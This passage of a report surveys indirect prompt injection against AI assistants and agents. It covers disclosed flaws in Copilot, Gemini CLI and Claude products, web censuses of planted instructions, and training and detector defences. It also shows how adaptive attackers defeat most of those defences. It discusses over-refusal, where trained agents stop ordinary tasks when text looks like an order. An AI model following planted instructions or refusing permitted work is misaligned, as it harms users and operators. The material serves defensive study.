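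The best-known case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's emails and documents. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw it named EchoLeak. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could have obtained sensitive information without the user doing anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by June.

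SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that customers did not have to install anything and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. A victim would have had little reason to notice such a theft, so Microsoft's assurance depends mainly on its own records, though it was better placed than anyone else to check.

In December 2025, the firm Aikido Security disclosed a flaw in the public code repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. SmarterArticles reports that a researcher used it to expose several of the repository's access keys, including one for Google Cloud. The planted instructions were in an ordinary problem report, which the repository accepted from outsiders. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

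Some flaws in AI products resemble prompt injection but don't depend on misleading the model. Check Point Research found that a project's settings file could make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run an attacker's command before the developer had seen the file. The software around the model acted on the settings file, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented this. A second flaw could expose a developer's access keys. Patches have fixed both flaws.

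*AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) describes how another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Constantin presents this and three other attacks on agents as examples of a single flaw. But this attack worked because Claude for Chrome failed to check whether a click had really come from the user, not because it read a planted instruction. Ordinary code can reliably check the source of a click, whereas no equally reliable check exists for a sentence in a problem report.

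Security researchers found and reported all of these flaws. The cases show that widely used products had serious weaknesses, but not how many criminals were exploiting them.

### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues tried to count planted instructions on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They found 9,676 pages with at least one planted instruction, or about eight in every million. Adding results from two services that scan for machines connected to the internet brought the total to 11,722 pages.

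Most of the authors were not attacking anyone else's site. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 81% of the instructions on their own pages. Comments and other user posts, the category closest to the stove review, accounted for only 220 instructions, or 1.8%. Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the full collection by purpose, sometimes giving one instruction several purposes:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
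|---|---:|
| Disrupt the system, mostly by making it output rubbish | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract hidden instructions or secrets | 13 |

Many of these authors were defending their work from software that collects web pages, so calling all 15,387 instructions attacks would be misleading. Only 13 instructions attempted extraction, but Khodayari and colleagues note that customer-support chatbots were among the main targets of those attempts. Such chatbots may have access to customer records, so even rare attempts could do serious damage.

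Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found tried to replace the model's task directly, but their search method biased this count. They searched for almost 4,000 known phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and then reviewed the matches. Many of those phrases were themselves orders to replace the task, so a high share was to be expected. The search would have missed most polite requests or false claims written for a chatbot.

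The archive also contains little from social media or pages behind a login, and no private email. It could also miss planted text that a site shows only to AI agents. The study's figures are therefore a minimum for the public web, and they give almost no information about inboxes and company documents, where a successful injection might be worth more to an attacker.

Google searched the same archive using known phrases, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, guidance for AI summaries and efforts to keep agents away. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments or jokes, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number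 of detections, so the increase may amount to only a few pages.

Some attempts are clearly criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One used fake software documentation for a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers also tried to raise their pages in search results, as Greshake and colleagues had predicted. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has reported its first sighting of planted text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. These reports are good evidence that criminals are trying indirect injection. To show harm, they would also have to document an agent that paid or an advertisement that got through because of the planted text.

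### The fivefold rise in detections

Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, reports that the rate at which the company's products detected long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. It puts the May figure at nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, which implies roughly 0.2% in March. The rate for short malicious inputs stayed about the same. The finding is often repeated as a fivefold rise in detections of indirect injection, which is broader than the original result.

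Check Point Research calls the rise "consistent with" indirect injection becoming an operational threat, because planted text often arrives inside long documents, web pages or tool results. That inference is reasonable, but users can also type or paste long inputs, so length is only a rough guide to who wrote the malicious part.

Other changes could have contributed. Check Point Research notes that prompts came to include more outside content as companies adopted agents. If the 1% is a share of all prompts, more long prompts would raise it even if the same proportion of long prompts contained attacks. A detector may also flag harmless text. In Google's early searches, most matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection, and a company's assistant might well read the same articles.

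Check Point has a commercial interest in showing that the threat is growing, and the figures come from its own detector. But it also published the flat trend for short inputs, which makes the rise for long ones somewhat more credible. The rates cover only January to May 2026 and only the traffic that Check Point sees.

A detection also shows only that a product identified some text as malicious. In the shop example, a detector could flag the stove review as soon as the software retrieved it, before the model answered and even if nothing was ever posted. The count would include failed and blocked attacks but omit successful ones that the product missed. A fivefold rise in detections therefore doesn't imply a fivefold rise in stolen data, and Check Point's figure doesn't estimate how much harm successful attacks caused.

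### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Thieves used an internal AI tool in the attack that took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attackers had spent months getting into employees' computers, in one case by giving an engineer a fake coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used the engineer's computer and the AI tool to gain control of systems belonging to two other developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty Binance's wallets.

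*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes a public statement from Binance that lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among several techniques. The published findings don't describe any planted text or show what the attackers got the tool to do. Someone who already controls an employee's computer may be able to use that employee's tools directly, without misleading a model. The theft is good evidence that an internal AI tool can be useful to an intruder, but it is not a confirmed case of indirect injection.

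## Training and filtering against injected instructions

A developer can train a model to give planted text less weight, and an operator can add a detector, a separate program that screens text before the model reads it. Both methods stop many attacks, but published estimates of how many vary widely, mainly because some tests use a fixed list of attacks and others use attackers who keep trying.

### Teaching a model to rank its instructions

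*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool results. The method changes only the training examples, so the model still receives an ordinary labelled conversation and produces an ordinary reply.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and go through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of source i, then

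$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the camping shop's system prompt rules out discounts. If a customer asks for a reply in Spanish, many replies satisfy both the shop and the customer, so the model should write in Spanish. If he asks for 15% off, no reply satisfies both, so the model should keep to the shop's rule. If he asks for Spanish and the discount together, the formula taken literally would have the model ignore both requests, so in practice a model has to weigh each instruction separately. If the system prompt doesn't mention discounts, asking for one creates no conflict under the formula.

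Wallace and colleagues built two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread them across the system prompt and the user's message. The correct answer was the one the model would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the correct answer was usually the one the model would have given without the lower-ranking instruction. If that left no sensible answer, the correct response was a refusal. To get examples of indirect injection, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it when those instructions misled the first model.

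The training improved resistance by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on types of attack that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training examples. Putting the same ranking in the system prompt without the training was much less effective.

The typical failure of this training is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble attacks. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on two tests made up of such requests, though Wallace and colleagues expected little effect in ordinary use. Their training examples also treated every instruction on a web page as illegitimate. This made the examples easier to write, but a model that followed the rule strictly could not use a page that asks for a confirmation code.

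The method also depends on the operator's software labelling each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more influence to any text the software has labelled as privileged. If the camping shop's software pasted product reviews into the system prompt, the training would give the reviewers more influence over the chatbot. More ranks allow finer distinctions, but earlier published methods stopped at three or four, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains a model on five.

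### Learning from an attacker that keeps trying

Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, replaced the fixed examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They used very easy tasks, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that a low score would nearly always mean the model had mishandled a conflict. A short program scored each reply, so the training did not rely on another model's judgement.

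A second model, the attacker, wrote the conflicting messages. It tried each one on the current version of the model being trained, saw the score, and revised the message until it ran out of attempts. As the model being trained improved, the attacker had to find harder messages.

A model can score well in this kind of training by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the system prompt contains a password and states that it isn't confidential, and a refusal counts as a failure. When they left these requests out, the average score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on sensitive questions fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Resistance to attack rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, so a developer who looked only at resistance would have picked the less helpful model.

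With the harmless requests included, the training raised GPT-5-Mini's average resistance across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also made the model's answers in ordinary conversation slightly worse. Judges preferred them to those of an older model, o1, 71% of the time before the training and 66% afterward.

### Separate channels for prompt and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a different design, inspired by the parameterised queries that protect databases. The operator's program submits the prompt and the data as two separate inputs. A front end deletes anything in the data that imitates its special separator tokens, then uses those tokens to join the two inputs. The combined text goes to a model trained to follow instructions only in the prompt part.

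To train that model, Chen and colleagues left at least half of a standard set of examples unchanged. In most of the others, they added a stray instruction to the data and supplied a correct answer that ignored it. Hand-written attacks then succeeded at most 2% of the time on two models of about 7 billion parameters, with almost no loss in answer quality. Attacks that a computer had tuned to the particular model succeeded far more often. The success rate of the strongest kind fell only from 97% to 58% on one model and from 99% to 56% on the other. As with the rotated vectors in *ASIDE*, reliably marking the data did not guarantee that the model would ignore instructions inside it.

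*SecAlign* (2024) changed the training signal. Each example contains an input with a planted instruction, a wanted answer to the real prompt, and an unwanted answer to the planted one. For each answer, the method divides the probability that the model in training gives it by the probability that the original model gave it. If r_w is this ratio for the wanted answer and r_l is the ratio for the unwanted one, training reduces the quantity

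$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r_w}{r_l}\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. L falls when the wanted answer becomes more probable, or the unwanted one less probable, than in the original model. *StruQ* trained a model only to give the wanted answer, while this method also trains it to avoid the unwanted one. Computer-tuned attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against this method as against *StruQ*.

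*SecAlign* had a serious side effect, which *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) traced to the position of the planted instructions. *SecAlign* had always put them at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. For an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. When a user asked one trained model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty reply.

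Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data. They tested the result on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents use tools to do simulated office, banking and travel tasks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then completed 84.5% of the tasks, up from 15.5%. The original model had completed 59.8%, partly because it often failed to produce usable tool requests. The other models they tested showed no such gain over their originals.

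AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against the retrained Llama model 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. The retrained model also correctly rephrased sentences worded as commands 78.9% of the time, against 19.8% for the original, so it had learned to do more than ignore commands. In a separate test, computer-tuned attacks still succeeded 47.1% of the time, and Chen and colleagues state that prompt injection is not solved. Their method also assumes an honest user, so it does not protect against direct injection.

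Results for these methods also depend on the choice of test tasks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested Meta's released versions of *StruQ* and *SecAlign*. In the earlier reports, computer-tuned attacks had success scores of 4% and zero. On a more varied set of tasks, the scores were above 80% for *StruQ* on two benchmarks and 72% for *SecAlign* on one of them.

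### Detectors and false alarms

Most operators can't retrain the model they rent, but they can screen its input with a detector. A detector is usually a small language model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. It scores each passage, such as a product review or a customer's message. If the score is above a threshold, the software blocks or deletes the passage. Otherwise, the chatbot reads it as usual. Some operators screen the chatbot's replies in the same way.

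Choosing the detector's threshold is difficult because attacks are rare. In an invented example, a company runs chatbots for many shops and screens 5,000,000 harmless messages and 500 attacks each month. At the sensitive setting, the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and catches 90% of attacks. At the cautious setting, it wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages but catches 60% of attacks.

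| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless messages flagged | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Attacks caught | 450 | 300 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 1.8% | 10.7% |

At the sensitive setting, more than 98% of flags are false alarms. If the software blocks every flagged message, 25,000 honest messages a month go unanswered. If employees review each flag for one minute, they spend about 424 hours a month on it, and most will soon start clicking "allow" without reading. The cautious setting avoids most of these false alarms but misses four times as many attacks.

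In a laboratory test where half the messages were attacks, over 99% of the same detector's flags at the sensitive setting would be correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the proportion of attacks differs. An operator therefore needs to know a detector's false-alarm rate on the operator's own traffic before buying it.

The 90% catch rate also applies only to attackers who try once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer.

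Ma and colleagues found that two detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, even with no attack under way, because they wrongly flagged and removed harmless material that the agents needed. The attacks that detectors miss are often passages that contain nothing suspicious, such as a false note about a company procedure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks but can't be the main defence.

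### Testing against attackers who adapt

A fixed test runs a defence against a list of known attacks. It is quick and easy to repeat, but the developer may have trained the defence on similar attacks, and a real attacker can try different ones. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts each attempt based on the results of earlier ones. Cryptographers have long tested their systems this way, on the principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

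Nasr and colleagues, a team of 14 that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied this standard to 12 published defences. Three added warnings or markings to the prompt, three retrained the model, four were detectors, and two relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

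AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against the retrained *Meta-SecAlign* model 2% of the time, but the rate rose to 96% when attackers could adapt their attacks. For two of the prompt-based defences, it rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard held up better than the other detectors, but attackers still beat it 71% of the time. Secrecy did not help much either, since attackers beat one defence with a hidden check 76% of the time without knowing about the check, and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked.

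Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, so the results don't estimate how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The tests also differed between defences, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and two of the 12 were mainly defences against jailbreaks. The study is still very strong evidence that the original near-zero figures were not a reliable measure of security.

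Ma and colleagues recall that the same thing happened earlier in image recognition, where many defences for classifiers did well on fixed attacks and then failed once somebody adapted the attack to them. A later study broke 13 more defences, even though their designers had already tested them against attacks adapted to them. Passing such a test shows only that those particular testers didn't break the defence, and they may have lacked skill or given up too soon.

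The size of the improvement also depends on whether researchers count attempts or tasks. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after its training, and paid a bounty for each task, usually $510, split among those who succeeded. Before the training, 1.5% of attempts worked, but people made about 33 attempts at each task and succeeded in 36.2% of tasks. After it, 0.4% of attempts worked, and people succeeded in 11.7% of tasks despite making about 52 attempts at each. When a second copy of the model checked every reply, people succeeded in 7.1% of tasks.

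That second check had done little for the trained model on fixed tests. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model against GPT-5-Mini after GPT-5-Mini's own training had stopped. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, but it climbed more slowly when the second check was in place.

### AutoDojo and GPT-Red

Human contests are expensive, and each one is different. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo so that other researchers could run adaptive tests cheaply and repeat them. Over six rounds, a language model writes a text to plant, is told only whether the attack worked, and uses that result to write the next one. It isn't told which defence is in use. Each text has to work across several user requests, since an attacker who plants text in a public place can't know what the next user will ask.

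The researchers tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, switching from fixed attacks to AutoDojo's raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against a third filter, DataFilter. Attacks again succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. PIGuard missed 54.2% of attacks when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Most of the defences that restrict an agent's tools did much better.

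These attackers were far weaker than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which probably explains much of the difference between 28% and 71% for PIGuard, though the two studies also used different models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. Ma and colleagues also show that a poor defence can look effective if the model it protects already resists the attacks. The fixed attacks rarely work on Claude Haiku 4.5 even without a defence, so any defence tested on that model would seem nearly perfect.

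Developers can also use automated attackers to improve a model before release. This is a form of red-teaming, or attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI was already doing this for its Atlas browser in 2025, and its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model only to attack other models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind.

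GPT-Red and a group of defending models trained together in simulated settings. Each setting specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red received a reward when an attack succeeded, while a defender received one for resisting the attack and also finishing the user's task, so refusing everything earned no reward. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but does not give the public access to GPT-Red.

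OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human attackers in settings that were new to it. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Nine months earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* had reported a comparison in which human contestants together succeeded in every scenario and an automated search succeeded in 69%. The two contests differed too much to compare precisely, but automated attackers have clearly become much stronger.

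GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the resulting models, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, though TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average of 3.77% for OpenAI's tests of indirect injection. GPT-Red also supplied the training examples, so the lower figure shows that the model learned to resist that attacker. A person using a different approach might succeed more often. OpenAI reports that the model kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

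### When the attacks repeat one another

An automated attacker may keep repeating the first trick that works instead of finding others. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this problem for both indirect injection and jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the aim as making attacks more varied while keeping them successful.

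*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes better training data. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods neither had seen.

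They did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained both models in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of recorded good behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attack methods worked on.

| Model and training | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
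| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 | 6 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, a result Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Most of the differences are only one or two tasks. For the Llama model, the two collections were also almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those rows hardly test the effect of having more. The first row is the main evidence that more attacks can leave an agent easier to hijack. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that a larger collection does not guarantee a better defence.

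It also does not show that training is worse than no training. Zorz notes that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on all of them against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues suspect that the attacks in each collection were too alike. Both tools earn rewards for variety, but the rewards measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's creators had found that it could earn them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. To check, He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique and measured how well each collection accounted for a set of unseen attacks. Both collections stopped improving early, although the tools went on to find thousands more successful attacks. This is a good explanation for why the extra attacks added little, but a weaker one for why PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's.

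Training also made the agents less useful. The Llama model completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and as few as 15.5% after imitation training, the method that made it hardest to attack. He and colleagues suggest that agents learn to stop work whenever a document contains something that looks like an order. If so, the agents resist injection partly because they abandon their tasks.

The PIPETTE system gives the attacking model an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique missing from its collection. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers who revised their texts over about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against each of the three models tested this way. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%.

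## What measured attack rates show

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported how well their new models resisted almost the same collection of planted instructions. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published alongside the model, gives an 8.5% chance for the same number of attempts against GPT-6 Astra. In another of Anthropic's tests, 56.87% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. To interpret an attack success rate, readers need to know how many attempts it covers, who the attacker was, which safeguards were running and what kind of work the agent was doing.

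The September figures describe a slightly older model, because Anthropic released an upgrade on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### A test that several developers share

The security company Gray Swan built the shared test with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. Gray Swan runs public contests in which contestants write planted instructions meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make an unwanted payment. For the test, it kept the entries that worked across many models. Anthropic's version has 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios, and OpenAI's has 1,810 attacks. For each scenario, Gray Swan estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, then averages those estimates.

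| Model | July 2026 test (1,130 attacks) | September 2026 test (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The attacks are a fixed set that contestants wrote for other models. Anthropic leaves those models out of the comparison because attacks tend to work better on the model they were written for. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that 1.0% probably understates how often contestants targeting Fable 5.1 would succeed.

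The safeguards differed too. Gray Swan tested the September Claude models with Anthropic's general filters for hacking and biology requests, but without Anthropic's special defences against injection. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection. A gap as small as the one between 8.5% and 9.2% is therefore weak evidence that one model resists attacks better than another, though these differences in testing are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.0% and 27.0%.

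Fable 5.1's average also combines settings with different attack rates. Its 15-attempt rate was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The last figure is the most relevant to the camping shop, whose chatbot only calls tools.

OpenAI's internal tests, which use GPT-Red, gave lower rates. GPT-Red also helps train OpenAI's models. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Direct attacks now succeed about 0.01% of the time. The indirect rate fell to about one-eighteenth, while the 15-attempt rate on Gray Swan's test fell only to about a third. A 15-attempt rate doesn't fall exactly in proportion to a single-attempt rate, but that explains little of the difference. Astra probably improved most against the kind of attacker it had trained with.

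### Why Claude Opus 5 has two figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reported a 2.0% chance that an attack on the model would succeed within 15 attempts. Less than six weeks later, the card for Fable 5.1 reported 4.8% for Opus 5. In the meantime, Gray Swan had run new contests, and the test had grown from 28 scenarios to 37.

Anthropic had also changed the test conditions. In July, Gray Swan tested Opus 5 without added safeguards. By September, Anthropic required external testers to keep its general filters on. When one of these filters detects a request related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Fallbacks made almost no difference to Fable 5.1's rate on Gray Swan's test, so the new attacks probably account for most of the rise in Opus 5's rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also rose between the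 two tests.

Comparing attack rates across the July and September tests is misleading. In September, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%, almost five times the 1.0% for the newer Fable 5.1. Comparing that 1.0% with Opus 5's July rate of 2.0% would make the difference look only twofold. Astra's 8.5% should likewise be compared with Opus 5's September rate, not its July rate.

Opus 5 also has two figures for coding, and here the fallback to Opus 4.8 seems to explain the difference. On the same 40 scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in July and 2.68% in September. By September, Opus 4.8 was answering 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5, whose requests never went to Opus 4.8, stayed at 0.3%. If Gray Swan had made the attacker stronger between the tests, Sonnet 5's rate should have risen too.

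Some July figures were wrong. Developers can run many Claude models with or without "thinking", the private reasoning a model writes before it answers. Gray Swan found that its "without thinking" tests of the Claude 5 models had run with thinking on, because a default setting had changed. For Opus 5 operating a computer without thinking, the attack success rate was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% in the September correction. Fallbacks may account for some of that change, but the rate with thinking on fell from 0.54% to 0.18% between the same two reports. The mistake had probably made the model look much safer without thinking than it was.

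### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

For its coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade practises on earlier Claude models in the same 40 scenarios that the test uses, then makes 200 attempts at each scenario against the new model. Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. These are the results with thinking on:

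| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

Probes are detectors that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by about four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The percentage of attempts that succeed matters most to a company that expects one stray attack. If the company expects a persistent attacker who wants one particular thing, such as its source code, the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt is more informative.

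Measured attack rates also depend heavily on the attacker. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% without any change to the model. OpenAI found that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, far outperformed human attackers. A low rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak.

Anthropic describes the stronger Shade as a stress test and does not expect such high rates in practice. Real attackers don't usually know how their target is set up, and every failed attempt increases the risk of detection. Both points are reasonable for a company's private coding agent but apply less well to a shop's public chatbot, because anyone can open it, pose as a customer and easily try again. The prankster with the stove review could ask the chatbot about the stove to see whether the planted passage works.

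When the stronger Shade attacked Fable 5.1, a filter meant to stop misuse for hacking sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, which failed on almost nine in ten of them. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself and never followed an injected instruction, so every successful attack came through the fallback to Opus 4.8. The filter had thus sent many requests to a model that was easier to hijack. But these results don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks it didn't face, because the most dangerous ones may also have looked the most like hacking and been filtered out.

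### Why one setting says little about another

In February 2026, Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showed a lower attack success rate in coding than in computer use. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports a rate of 0% in coding, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer without added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat.

By September the order had reversed. Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 in coding but in only 0.07% (two of 2,800) when the model operated a computer. However, Gray Swan had strengthened its attacker for coding, and without equally strong attackers in both settings, these rates can't show which is more dangerous.

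Anthropic tests browser agents in a third way, making ten attempts in each of 110 simulated environments. The environments contain attacks that testers first developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Without added safeguards, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and these successes were spread across ten environments. With "auto mode", which combines the probes with a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls, no attempts succeeded.

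If a fraction q of all similar environments were vulnerable, a random sample of 110 would miss every vulnerable one with probability (1 − q)^110, which is 5% when q is about 2.7%. So even if Anthropic had picked its environments at random, a result of zero could not rule out with 95% confidence that one in 40 similar environments is vulnerable. Anthropic chose them by hand and used attacks aimed at an older model, which adds uncertainty that this calculation does not include.

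### What repetition does to the odds

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A single attack attempt on Opus 4.6 succeeds 17.8% of the time. If every attempt independently had that chance, the probability of at least one success would be 94.7% after 15 attempts and almost exactly 100% after 200. VentureBeat reports an actual rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards, so the attempts can't all have had the same independent 17.8% chance of success.

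The two percentages suggest why, since they equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later cards list 14 scenarios for this setting. Without safeguards, the attacker most likely failed all 200 attempts at three of them. If those three were impossible and the other 11 equally easy, each attempt at one of the 11 would need a 22.7% chance of success to produce the 17.8% average. The attacker would then have succeeded in about 77% of the scenarios after 15 attempts, and the next 185 would have added less than two percentage points.

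Whenever some scenarios are easier than others, putting their average rate into the formula gives too high an answer. Repeated successes in an easy scenario raise the average without adding any new scenarios. The size of the error varies a great deal:

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer (February) | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
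| Opus 5, operating a computer (July) | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's test (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's test (September) | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |

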